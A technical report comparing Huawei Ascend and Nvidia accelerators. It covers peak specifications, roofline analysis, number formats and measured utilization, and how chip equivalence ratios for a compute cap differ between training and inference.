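# Huawei Ascend and Nvidia accelerators: how performance ratios differ between training and inference, and what that means for a compute cap

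## The chips, the workloads and the ratio between them

An AI accelerator is a processor for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work in a neural network. The American company Nvidia dominates the world market. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, a maker of telecoms equipment and phones, whose accelerators are called Ascend. US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Huawei has taken over much of the market there. According to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that Ascend has probably overtaken Nvidia in China, based on the figures Huawei can gather. Xu gave no market shares or method.

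Two states may therefore come to own different hardware. If they wanted a compute cap, an agreed limit on the AI computing hardware each may hold or use, they would have to decide how many Ascend chips count as one Nvidia chip. A single ratio is enough only if the chips' relative performance is the same for every workload, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. Companies use accelerators both to train new models and to run finished ones (inference), and the two jobs strain different parts of a chip. Analysts cited in ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) say that training in China still often relies on US chips, even as Chinese AI companies adopt domestic ones.

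### The two chip families

Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, is the usual baseline for comparison. Nvidia built the H800 for Chinese customers after US rules barred the H100 from China. The H800 matches the H100 in AI arithmetic but has slower links between chips, so Ascend can look better against the H800 than against the H100 in work that requires chips to exchange a lot of data. Blackwell, the generation after the H100, joins two large pieces of silicon in one product.

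Huawei's first Ascend 910 came out in 2019, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made it until US sanctions ended the arrangement in 2020. The 910B is the redesign for the Chinese foundry SMIC. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found at least four models under that name, with 20 to 25 active cores and rated speeds from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The slowest also has half the memory bandwidth of the others, meaning it can move half as much data each second between its memory and its arithmetic units. A result for "the 910B" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the model, since the fastest is rated about 40 percent above the slowest. Confusingly, one model of the 2019 generation is named "910 B", with a space.

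The 910C puts two compute dies in one package. *StrataCL* (2026) describes each die as having 24 cores, the same number *ENEC* (2026) gives for a 910B2, so a 910C is roughly two 910Bs side by side. Huawei links up to 384 910Cs into a "supernode", a group of chips on one very fast network. The cloud version is called CloudMatrix384. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of 910Cs. Its engineers often drop the C from the chip's name. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses "Ascend 910", which is also the name of the 2019 chip, so readers can tell which chip is meant only from the mention of two dies.

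The newer 950 series comes in two versions. Xu (2025) explained in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the 950PR and 950DT share a compute die but differ in memory. The PR has cheaper, slower memory and suits reading prompts, while the DT has faster memory and suits writing answers and training models. Huawei's designers therefore expect the type of workload to matter enough to justify two products. Supernodes of 950s were in commercial use by September 2026, and Cooter (2026) reported in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* that the 960DT should follow in the first quarter of 2027.

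### Training, prefill and decode

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the actual next tokens. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers to compute a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it needs gradients both for the parameters and for the signals between layers. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per parameter per token.

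Training a large model takes thousands of chips at once. Each chip handles a share of the data or a part of the model, and before the next step the chips must exchange gradients so that every copy of the model stays the same. The slowest chip or link therefore sets the pace for all of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, notes that frontier training takes tens of thousands of chips, and that at this scale communication overhead grows and arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data.

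Inference needs only the forward pass, which runs in two stages. During prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, since they are available from the start. It uses each parameter it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is usually the limit. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must read the parameters again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens.

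Decode can leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. At 16 bits, a parameter takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, so a chip serving a single user does about one operation for each byte it fetches. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) divides the H100's rated arithmetic by its memory bandwidth and gets about 295 operations per byte. Serving many users together helps, because the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. But each user's KV cache is separate and grows with the length of the conversation, so memory bandwidth often remains the limit.

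Training can be grouped with either prefill or decode. Zuo and colleagues call it typically compute-intensive, which would put it with prefill. Xu groups it with decode because both need fast memory and fast links between chips. The two descriptions are compatible because a training run does an enormous amount of arithmetic on each chip and also stalls if the network is slow. So how an Ascend chip compares with an Nvidia chip in prefill is not enough to predict how it compares in training.

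Post-training, the work on a model after its initial training, makes training and inference even harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model writes many answers (decode), a scoring procedure grades them, and the chips then update the parameters (training). The balance between decode and training differs from one run to the next.

### Number formats

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number. BF16 and FP16 use 16. FP8 uses 8 and is a floating-point format, so it can represent both very large and very small values. INT8 also uses 8 bits but stores evenly spaced whole numbers, and software must choose a scaling factor to fit the data into the range they cover. Halving the bits halves the memory traffic and, on most accelerators, about doubles the rated speed.

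The 910C supports BF16, FP16 and INT8 but lacks FP8, which the H100 has. This is a modest handicap for inference. Zuo and colleagues converted the finished DeepSeek-R1 model to INT8, searching for good scaling factors in advance and leaving the most sensitive operations at higher precision. Training is harder to do in INT8 because the parameters keep changing and gradients vary enormously in size. A developer with H100s can do much of the training arithmetic in FP8, while a developer with 910Cs will mostly use BF16. Huawei added FP8 with the 950 series.

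### From peak performance to divergence

Peak performance is the most arithmetic operations per second a chip can theoretically do in a given number format. CSET reproduces Huawei's figures for the 910B by multiplying 8,704 operations per cycle per core by the number of cores and the clock speed. For a 910B3, with 20 cores at 1.8 billion cycles per second, the result is 313 trillion operations per second. Peak figures also depend on which operations are counted. CSET attributes a quarter of the 910B's rated gain over the 2019 chip to the fact that Huawei began counting operations from a second type of arithmetic unit.

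Delivered throughput is the useful work a chip actually does per second, such as tokens processed. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) connects it with the peak. It is the share of peak performance that goes into the arithmetic the model itself requires:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{operations per token}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak performance per chip}}$$

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training a model of that design takes about 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion operations per token. Suppose a chip with a peak of 1,000 trillion operations per second trains on 1,500 tokens per second. It does 333 trillion useful operations per second, so its MFU is 33 percent.

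The equivalence ratio *R* is the work one Ascend chip does in a given time, divided by the work one Nvidia reference chip does on the same task. Measured on training it is the training ratio, and measured on inference the inference ratio. The divergence *D* compares them:

$$R = \frac{\text{throughput per Ascend chip}}{\text{throughput per Nvidia chip}}, \qquad D = \frac{R_{\text{inference}}}{R_{\text{training}}}$$

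A divergence of 1 means a single ratio works for both training and inference. In a hypothetical example, if an Ascend chip did 0.6 of an H100's work in inference and 0.3 in training, the divergence would be 2. A cap that used the inference ratio would then overstate the training capacity of a fleet of Ascend chips by a factor of two.

Two chips are doing "the same task" only if the model, the length of prompts and answers, and the speed each user receives all match. The system that Zuo and colleagues tested delivers less than a third as many tokens per second when each user must get a new token every 15 milliseconds instead of every 50. Prefill and decode also have different ratios, so the overall inference ratio depends on how much time a workload spends in each stage. For a service that summarizes long documents in a few lines, it will be close to the prefill ratio.

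Throughput equals peak performance times MFU, divided by the operations per token. If both chips run the same model, the operations per token cancel, and the equivalence ratio splits into two factors:

$$R = \frac{\text{peak}_{\text{Ascend}}}{\text{peak}_{\text{Nvidia}}} \times \frac{\text{MFU}_{\text{Ascend}}}{\text{MFU}_{\text{Nvidia}}}$$

If the ratio of the chips' peak throughputs is the same in training and inference, it cancels out of the divergence, which then depends only on how busy each chip's arithmetic units stay in the two kinds of work. The ratio can change if the chips use different number formats. If an H100 trains in FP8 and a 910C in BF16, but both use 8-bit formats for inference, the H100's advantage in peak throughput is up to twice as large in training as in inference. This can produce a divergence of up to 2 with no difference in MFU.

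Epoch AI's measure, the H100-equivalent, uses only the first factor. It expresses a quantity of hardware as the number of H100s with the same rated performance, which in effect assumes that Ascend and Nvidia chips reach the same MFU. Epoch AI says the measure leaves out memory, software and the shape of the workload, among other things, and thinks it probably overstates Huawei's realized performance.

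### Dies and packages

All these ratios are per chip, but "chip" can mean either a die, which is one piece of silicon, or a package, which is the finished device with one or more dies and their memory. The choice makes no difference for the H100, whose package holds a single compute die, but it changes the figure for the 910C by a factor of two.

The confusion arises because software can address each die of a 910C as a separate device, with its own memory and share of the model. Zuo and colleagues run decode on 160 packages as 320 separate workers, one per die, yet report throughput per package. A node, the basic server unit, holds eight "NPUs" in CloudMatrix384, meaning eight packages, while a standard node in *Ascend to Science* (2026) has four physical chips, "or eight NPU dies". On its own, "eight NPUs" in a paper on the 910C can therefore mean either eight packages or four. Memory figures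 are ambiguous in the same way. The specification table in *AMLA* (2025) lists 64 GB, the amount for one die, while *SMC-AI* (2026) gives 128 GB for the package and adds the figure per die.

Specialists can also confuse per-package and per-die figures. CSET noticed that Huawei's documents first gave the top 910C model 50 cores and later 24, and concluded that Huawei had cut the chip back to the level of the 910B. But later papers describe 24 cores on each of two dies, so the documents had probably switched from counting cores per package to counting them per die.

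Counting dies instead of packages can also distort comparisons with Nvidia's products. Xu said a Huawei system with 8,192 chips would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's planned NVL144. But the 144 in that name counts GPU dies, which sit in 72 packages. Counted by package, the Huawei system would have about 114 times as many processors.

Some papers give enough data to work out whether their figures are per die or per package. Zuo and colleagues report throughput both per NPU and per trillion operations per second of peak performance, and dividing the first by the second gives a peak of about 1,500 trillion per NPU. By CSET's formula, two dies with the 24 cores and 1.8 GHz clock of a 910B2 have a peak of 752 trillion at 16 bits, or 1,504 trillion at 8 bits if the rate doubles. The 8-bit result matches the paper's peak, so its figures are per package.

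This error distorts the divergence only when the training and inference ratios count chips differently. If both count dies, each ratio is half its proper size and the mistake cancels. But suppose a 910C did 0.6 of an H100's work in both training and inference. If a training paper counted dies and a serving paper counted packages, they would report 0.3 and 0.6, and comparing them would show a divergence of 2 where none exists.

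From here on, "one chip" means one package for both Huawei and Nvidia, and any conversion from dies appears beside the figure. Customers buy packages, and an inspector could count them in a data center. For a run that kept both dies busy, the exact throughput per chip is the total throughput divided by the number of packages. If a test used only one die, doubling its result gives an upper limit, because two dies that share a job must also exchange data, and the link between them carries at most 540 GB per second, about a third of the bandwidth between each die and its own memory.

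## What the specifications predict

On paper, a 910C has about three quarters of an H100's arithmetic speed and nearly the same memory bandwidth. If training uses BF16 on both chips, the equivalence ratio should therefore change little from one workload to another. If training uses FP8 on the Nvidia chip, the inference ratio should be two to two and a half times the training ratio.

### The published figures

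The table gives peak performance in TFLOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Link speeds count traffic in one direction.

| Chip | BF16 peak (TFLOPS) | 8-bit peak (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link to other chips (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 560–800 (estimate) | 64 (slowest model 32) | 1.6 (slowest model 0.8) | not listed |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 (INT8) | 128 | 3.2 | 392 |
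| H100 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8 or INT8) | 80 | 3.35 | 450 |
| H800 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8 or INT8) | 80 | 3.35 | below 450 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 4,500 (FP8) | 180 | 8 | 900 |

The 910B figures come from CSET, except for the 8-bit range, which assumes double the 16-bit speed, as on the 910C. The 910C figures and the H800's arithmetic and memory figures come from Zuo and colleagues, who do not give the H800's link speed. The B200 figures are the eight-chip server totals in NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) divided by eight, with BF16 taken as half of FP8.

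Nvidia's figures need two corrections before they can be compared with Huawei's. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 TFLOPS for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, but these figures apply only with "sparsity", when half the numbers in one of the matrices are zeros the chip can skip. The dense figures are half as large, so dividing the 910C's 752 TFLOPS by 1,979 gives 0.38, half the correct BF16 ratio. Nvidia also counts both directions in the H100's link speed of 900 GB/s, while Huawei's engineers count one.

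Sources disagree by a few percent about the 910C's throughput. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the 384-chip system at 300,000 TFLOPS, or about 780 per chip, which is 0.79 of an H100. Huawei's figure of 752 gives a ratio of 0.76. The 8-bit ratio is also 0.76, so the difference comes from the choice of source, not the number format. The calculations below use 752.

Sources agree less on link speed. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the equivalent of 350 GB/s for the 910C, and Epoch AI rounds to 400 GB/s. Tom's Hardware also lists 2,500 TFLOPS and 192 GB of memory for the B200, but those figures are for the version in Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

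Huawei's peak figure is also slightly higher than Nvidia's counting method would give, because it includes vector units, which handle simpler operations than matrix multiplication. Nvidia leaves such units out. CSET calculates that counting them would have raised the 2019 Ascend's peak from 320 to 340 TFLOPS. The same proportional correction would cut the 910C's peak to about 708 TFLOPS, or 0.72 of an H100's.

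### The roofline model

A chip can work no faster than its arithmetic units allow, and no faster than its memory can supply them with data. The roofline model combines the two limits. Let *P* be peak performance, *B* memory bandwidth and *I* the number of operations the chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory:

$$\text{attainable speed} = \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

Attainable speed rises linearly with *I* until *I* = *P*/*B*, then stays flat. At BF16, this threshold is 295 operations per byte for the H100 and 235 for the 910C.

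Below 235 operations per byte, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the equivalence ratio is 3.2/3.35 = 0.96. Above 295, arithmetic throughput limits both, and the ratio is 752/989 = 0.76. Between these thresholds, the ratio falls gradually from 0.96 to 0.76. At 8 bits, both chips' peak arithmetic throughput doubles, which doubles both thresholds but leaves the ratios the same. As long as the two chips use numbers of the same width, the ratio in this model stays between 0.76 and 0.96, so the divergence cannot exceed 0.96/0.76, or about 1.26.

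**Decode with few users.** A model with 30 billion parameters at 16 bits fills 60 GB. With a single user, *I* is 1. An H100 can read 60 GB about 56 times a second, which limits it to 56 tokens per second. The limit for a 910C is 53, or 0.96 times the H100's. Both chips use less than half a percent of their arithmetic capacity.

**Decode with many users.** When *b* users share each reading of the parameters, *I* rises to *b*, provided their KV caches are small enough to ignore. The 910C then reaches its arithmetic limit at 235 users and the H100 at 295, and above 295 users the ratio is 0.76. Long conversations can keep both chips below these limits. If each user's cache takes up 1 GB, every new token requires about 60 billion operations and the reading of at least a billion bytes, so *I* cannot exceed 60 however many users there are, and the ratio stays at 0.96.

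The roofline leaves out memory capacity, which can favor the 910C. With the same model and 1 GB caches, an H100 has room for 20 users and a 910C for 68. Reading its full memory takes the H100 24 milliseconds and the 910C 40, so the H100 writes about 840 tokens per second in total and the 910C 1,700. If the service only has to give each user a token every 50 milliseconds, one 910C does the work of two H100s. In general, a chip with memory *M*, of which parameters occupy *w*, and with a cache of *k* per user, has a throughput of

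$$\frac{B}{k}\left(1 - \frac{w}{M}\right)$$

When many chips share a model, *w* is small for each of them, the capacity advantage fades and the ratio falls back toward 0.96.

Models like DeepSeek-R1 need larger batches to reach the arithmetic limit because they divide most of their parameters into "experts", and each token passes through only 8 of the 256 in a layer. A batch must hold 32 × 235 = 7,520 tokens before the average expert processes 235 of them. The system that Zuo and colleagues built serves 96 users on each of 160 packages, or 15,360 in all, which comes to about 480 tokens per expert. Decode in its expert layers should therefore reach the arithmetic limit, with a ratio near 0.76.

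**Prefill.** Suppose a prompt of 4,096 tokens passes through a square matrix with 7,168 rows and columns. Each parameter is used in 8,192 operations. The chip must also read the matrix and the inputs and write the results, so it performs about 1,900 operations per byte moved. This is far above either bend, so the ratio is 0.76.

In training, a chip that processes 8,192 tokens between updates does about 49,000 operations per parameter (six per token). It must move the parameters, gradients, intermediate results and the running averages that guide each update. Even if this adds up to 50 bytes per parameter, *I* is about 1,000 operations per byte, and the ratio is again 0.76 if both chips use BF16.

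| Workload | Operations per byte | H100 limit (TFLOPS) | 910C limit (TFLOPS) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 user | 1 | 3.35 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Decode, 64 users, short conversations | 64 | 214 | 205 | 0.96 |
| Decode, 512 users, short conversations | 512 | 989 | 752 | 0.76 |
| Prefill, 4,096 tokens | about 1,900 | 989 | 752 | 0.76 |
| Training, both in BF16 | about 1,000 | 989 | 752 | 0.76 |
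| Training, H100 in FP8 | about 1,000 or more | 1,979 | 752 | 0.38 |

The third limit is the speed of the links between chips, where the comparison depends on how many chips must exchange data at full speed. For groups of up to eight chips, which fit in one H100 server, the 910C's links are 0.87 times as fast as the H100's. Nvidia's fast links don't extend beyond that server. Zuo and colleagues describe H800 clusters whose servers communicate over a 400-gigabit network (50 GB/s), while Huawei's fast network spans 384 chips. For groups of 9 to 384 chips, the 910C therefore has nearly eight times the bandwidth on paper. In larger groups the two are equal, because the 910C also has a 400-gigabit connection beyond its fast network. The published link speeds therefore give no reason to expect Ascend to do worse in training than in inference.

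### Number formats and the factor of two

In the last row of the table, the specifications do predict a divergence between training and inference. For inference, the 910C can use INT8, at 1,504 TFLOPS against the H100's 1,979. For training, it falls back to BF16, at 752 TFLOPS, while an H100 training in FP8 still peaks at 1,979. The peak ratio therefore drops to 0.38, or 0.39 with the estimate by Patel and colleagues.

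The predicted divergence is 0.76/0.38 = 2 for prefill and 0.96/0.38 = 2.5 for memory-bound decode. If both sides train in BF16, it falls to 1 for prefill and 1.26 for decode.

A factor of two is the upper end for prefill, because developers who train in FP8 usually keep some operations at higher precision. If a share *f* of the H100's training arithmetic runs in FP8 and the rest in BF16, a step takes 1 − *f*/2 times as long as it would in BF16 alone. The divergence for prefill is therefore

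$$D = \frac{1}{1 - f/2}$$

With half the arithmetic in FP8, *D* is 1.33, and with 80 percent it is 1.67. The prediction therefore depends on the training recipe, which an inspector could not determine from the hardware. It also assumes that FP8 training produces an equally good model from the same number of tokens.

The Ascend 950 series supports FP8, as the H100 does, but the 950DT still compares better in decode than in training. According to Epoch AI, the 950DT does 1,000 TFLOPS at FP8 and has 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Its ratio to an H100 is therefore 0.51 in prefill and FP8 training, and 1.19 in decode limited by memory bandwidth. The decode ratio is about 2.4 times the other, a divergence almost as large as the 910C's, because Huawei paired modest arithmetic throughput with fast memory. The 950PR has the same arithmetic throughput but only 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth, so its decode ratio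 is 0.48 and its divergence is close to 1.

### Epoch AI's two counts

The H100-equivalent in Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis is the closest existing measure to a conversion rate for a compute cap. For most chips, Epoch AI divides the dense FP8 peak by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. The 910C has no FP8 peak, so Epoch AI divides its FP16 peak by the H100's FP16 peak of 989 TFLOPS. In effect, this counts each FP16 operation as two FP8 operations, and a 910C counts as 0.76 to 0.79 of an H100. A comparison for a developer who trains in FP8 would divide the 910C's FP16 peak by 1,979 instead, which would halve the ratio.

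The choice suits inference and BF16 training. It also counts a 910C for more than a 950 (0.79 against 0.51), even though the 950 is the newer chip. That ranking is right on paper for prefill in 8-bit formats but wrong for FP8 training, because the 950 does 1,000 TFLOPS in FP8 and the 910C only about 750 in BF16.

Changing the 910C's ratio has a moderate effect on a national total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, 430,000 of them 910Cs and the rest 950s, and converts them to 880,000 H100-equivalents. Ratios of 0.79 for the 910C and 0.51 for the 950s reproduce that total. If the 910Cs counted at 0.39, the total would fall to about 710,000, a drop of nearly a fifth. For a country with only 910Cs, the total would fall by half.

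Epoch AI also counts H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's memory bandwidth by the H100's, which comes closer to measuring what matters in decode. By this measure, a 910C is worth 0.96 of an H100 and a 950DT is worth 1.19. All 1.5 million chips together are worth about 1.15 million H100s, 30 percent more than in the count based on arithmetic performance.

Epoch AI applies the bandwidth count to a smaller group, the chips Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. It estimates these at 0.3 million bandwidth-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, or 1.4 and 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's lead over these chips is nearly 200-fold in 2026 and about 100-fold in 2028 when measured by arithmetic, but 71-fold and 32-fold when measured by bandwidth. Huawei's relative position is therefore about three times better by bandwidth. Epoch AI explains that memory bandwidth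 has historically improved more slowly than arithmetic, so a lead of three or four years produces a smaller advantage in bandwidth.

The arithmetic count applies to same-format training and also to prefill, which is part of inference, so the two counts do not correspond to training and inference. The bandwidth count applies only to decode that is limited by memory bandwidth. Neither count applies when a 910C is compared with an Nvidia chip training in FP8.

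### A newer reference chip

A cap would also have to specify which Nvidia chip serves as the unit. Patel and colleagues put the 910C at a third of Blackwell's performance. Using a newer chip as the unit shrinks the 910C's ratios, but not all by the same factor. For example, NVIDIA's preliminary figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, are 4,000 TFLOPS per chip at BF16 and 17,500 at FP8, so halving the bits more than quadruples the speed.

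| 910C as a share of one: | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, both in BF16 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Training, Nvidia chip in FP8 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Prefill, both in 8-bit formats | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Decode that waits on memory, same number width | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The divergences against the B200 are about the same as against the H100, at 2 for prefill and 2.4 for decode with FP8 training on the Nvidia chips. Against Rubin, the decode divergence rises to 3.4. If the Rubin owner trained in BF16 but served in FP8, the prefill divergence would be about 0.5, so the 910C would compare better in training than in inference.

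Blackwell also supports FP4, a 4-bit format that the 910C lacks, and a B200 reaches 9,000 TFLOPS in it. If the B200's owner trains in FP8 and serves in FP4, the 910C's ratio is 0.17 in both training and prefill, so the divergence for prefill disappears. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, reaches 13,500 TFLOPS in FP4 with about the same FP8 speed as the B200. The divergence then falls to 0.67, meaning the 910C compares worse in prefill than in training. The common claim that Ascend is relatively better at inference therefore depends on Nvidia's customers serving models in 8-bit formats, or on decode being the larger part of the work.

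Comparing chips in the same nominal format can also mislead. Rubin's rated INT8 speed is only 250 trillion operations per second, because Nvidia has focused on other formats. The 910C's rated INT8 speed is six times that. A useful conversion has to compare each chip in the format its owner would choose.

### Software, networks and failures

The roofline gives a chip's maximum performance, and how close the chip comes to it depends heavily on software. Epoch AI cites measurements of a rack of 72 Nvidia B300-class chips, tested with each of two serving programs. At about 35 tokens per second per user, the rack delivered 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with the other. This almost fivefold difference is larger than any divergence calculated above for the H100.

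Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, is older and more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. xpu.pub's *Huawei’s Ascend 910C and 384-NPU CloudMatrix Fill China’s AI Void* argues that this holds Ascend back more in training than in inference, because inference needs less extensive software support and a company can train on Nvidia chips and run the finished model on others. If that is right, the training and inference ratios should diverge more than the specifications imply, though how much more has to be measured.

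Link speeds are a weak guide to how well a large network performs. Huawei's 384-chip supernode lets every chip send at full speed at once, but Epoch AI notes that the planned 8,192-chip version cannot. The larger system's figure of about 1 TB/s per chip is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Data for a distant chip then passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how much this would slow the system, such as how much data can cross from one half of it to the other. Congestion might barely slow a training run that keeps its heaviest traffic between neighboring chips, but a badly arranged run could spend much of its time waiting for data.

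Specification sheets also leave out failures. A 384-chip supernode contains 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back, whereas Nvidia's 72-chip rack uses copper for its internal links. Twenty supernodes would have about 138,000 transceivers. If each lasted 500 years on average (an invented figure), one would fail roughly every 32 hours. In a training run, a single fault can stop the whole job until engineers route around it or restart from a saved copy, because all the chips wait for one another. A company serving a model can usually send requests to other machines. This works less well as one copy of the model spreads over more chips, and the decode system that Zuo and colleagues tested spreads it over 160.

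## Tests of single operations and small training jobs

When engineers run the same operation on a 910C and an H100, the 910C comes close to the ratios that its specifications predict. Training a small model widens the gap a little. In a matched test, Ascend's MFU was 17 percent below the H100's with standard software and 9 percent below with software that an AI agent wrote for the purpose. A 910C with these MFUs would have a training ratio of 0.63 to 0.69, compared with 0.76 from the specifications, if both chips train in BF16.

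### Single operations

Zuo and colleagues timed the main operations in serving DeepSeek-R1 on one die of a 910C. They compared the results for attention and the exchange of tokens between experts with figures for DeepSeek's own software on the H800. The per-chip ratios below are upper limits because they are calculated by doubling the die's throughput.

Arithmetic speed limits large matrix multiplications. In six tests with INT8 inputs, the Ascend die reached 77 to 83 percent of its peak while using at most a fifth of its memory bandwidth. Zuo and colleagues give no H800 figure for this operation, but other measurements suggest that the two companies' matrix units are about equally efficient. *Ascend to Science* reports 324 TFLOPS at FP16 on a 910C die, or 85.5 percent of peak, and 259 TFLOPS on a 20-core 910B, or 88 percent. In *ForgeTrain*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured 66 to 82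 percent of peak on the H100 at BF16, using Nvidia's own matrix library. Their matrices came from a model with only half a billion parameters, and small matrices are harder to process efficiently, so the lower figures don't mean that Ascend's matrix units are more efficient.

Attention is the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Its speed can be limited by arithmetic or by memory, depending on the workload, and Zuo and colleagues tested both cases. When arithmetic was the limit, a 910C die reached 65.4 percent of its peak and the H800 reached 66.7 percent. When memory was the limit, the die used 84.1 percent of its bandwidth and the H800 used 89.6 percent. Multiplying the ratio of these percentages by the ratio of the chips' rated specifications makes a 910C worth 0.75 of an H800 when arithmetic is the limit and 0.90 when memory is.

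Token exchange depends on communication. In a model with experts, chips send each token to the chips that hold its experts ("dispatch"), then collect and add up the results ("combine"). Zuo and colleagues gave 128 tokens to each Ascend die and to each Nvidia chip. A 910C has two dies, so it handled twice as many tokens per round as an H800.

| Operation | Main limit | 910C die | H800 | Ratio per chip |
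|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, INT8 | Arithmetic | 77–83% of peak | no figure | – |
| Attention, many operations per byte | Arithmetic | 65.4% of peak | 66.7% of peak | 0.75 |
| Attention, few operations per byte | Memory bandwidth | 84.1% of bandwidth | 89.6% of bandwidth | 0.90 |
| Dispatch, 256 participants | Communication | 152 µs | 194 µs | 2.6 |
| Combine, 256 participants | Communication | 149 µs | 360 µs | 4.8 |

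Ascend's lead in communication is large, but smaller than its nearly eightfold advantage in nominal link speed. One reason is that the dispatch rate per die falls from 71 to 54 GB/s as the group grows from 8 to 256 participants, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to a bottleneck in their software. The comparison also disadvantages Nvidia in small groups, because the H800 figures come from the network between servers even for eight chips, which could have used the faster links inside one server.

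These results cover only the forward pass, because Huawei's engineers chose and tuned the operations for inference. Training uses the same kinds of operation, and none of the results suggests that Ascend should do worse at it. But the backward pass needs different code, and good performance in the forward pass doesn't guarantee good performance there. On the H100, He and colleagues found that attention in Nvidia's cuDNN library reached 47.8 percent of peak in the forward pass and 35.0 percent in the backward pass. Their AI agent wrote a backward version that reached 45.7 percent on the same chip.

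### Early tests of the Ascend 950PR

The public measurements of the newer 950PR cover the chip's layout and its memory latency, the delay before data arrives from memory. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested a version with 28 matrix cores and 128 GB of memory. They measured latency with pointer chasing, in which each read supplies the address of the next, so the chip cannot fetch ahead.

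A read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 copies of the test running at once, 182 nanoseconds with 56 copies, and 391 with 64. Each matrix core comes with two vector cores, for a total of 56 vector cores, so copies beyond the 56th probably had to wait for a second round. A program that splits its work into 64 equal pieces could therefore take about twice as long as one that uses 56.

Shan and Patel also compared access times from every core and found two groups, matching two dies. But Huawei's management software lists the 950PR as a single device with 128 GB, so device counts for the 950PR and the 910C are not directly comparable.

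Latency alone gives no equivalence ratio, but the tests show why the exact version of a chip matters. Code that divides its work evenly among 28 cores will be poorly suited to a version with fewer cores. According to Shan and Patel, the 950PR and 950DT have appeared in many versions with different core counts, memory and cache sizes. Only some dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei pairs weaker memory with weaker compute, whereas Nvidia sorts its chips by compute alone.

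### The same model trained on both chips

He and colleagues, who work mainly at Tsinghua University and the AI company ModelBest, wanted to know whether an AI agent could write faster training software than the standard frameworks, Megatron-LM for Nvidia chips and MindSpeed for Ascend. Comparing the chips was not their aim. The standard frameworks must support many models and machines, whereas the agent wrote a program from scratch for one model on one type of chip.

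The agent first had to reproduce the standard framework's intermediate results bit for bit. It could then reorganize the calculation, as long as it maintained training quality and made the program faster. In an Ascend run of 48,000 steps, the final loss (a measure of prediction error) was 1.3227 with one program and 1.3226 with the other. Average scores on eight benchmarks were 38.9 for the model trained with MindSpeed and 38.2 for the one trained with the agent's program. The speedup therefore caused little or no loss of quality.

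Only one model, MiniCPM5 1B, ran on both kinds of chip. It has about a billion parameters and is dense, meaning every token uses all of them. Each test used two devices and ran in BF16, with sequences of 4,096 tokens and 80 sequences per update. The operation count by He and colleagues is 7.94 billion per token on either chip. They added up the operations in each part of the model instead of using the rule of six operations per parameter.

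| Software | H100 MFU | Ascend MFU | Ascend MFU / H100 MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard frameworks | 48.5% | 40.2% | 0.83 |
| AI-written programs | 50.8% | 46.4% | 0.91 |

The comparison based on the AI-written programs is more reliable, because He and colleagues could not confirm that MindSpeed's throughput log uses the same operation count. If it does, new software closed about half the gap in MFU with no change to the hardware.

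The training ratio is the MFU ratio times the ratio of the chips' peaks. The H100 peak behind these figures is 989 TFLOPS, calculated from an attention test in the appendix in which about 860 billion operations took 1.90 milliseconds, at a stated 45.7 percent of peak. He and colleagues give no peak for the Ascend chip and call it only "Ascend 910". The best clue is that the agent's matrix code sets the number of cores to 20, which suggests a 910B3.

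*AscendFHE* (2026) puts the 910B3's matrix units alone at 295 TFLOPS, against 313 by CSET's formula. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives 376 TFLOPS for a 24-core 910B, the same as for one die of a 910C. The training ratio depends on which of these figures He and colleagues used:

| Ascend device and peak per die | Per die, standard software | Per die, AI-written | Per package, standard software | Per package, AI-written |
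|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-core 910B, 295 TFLOPS | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
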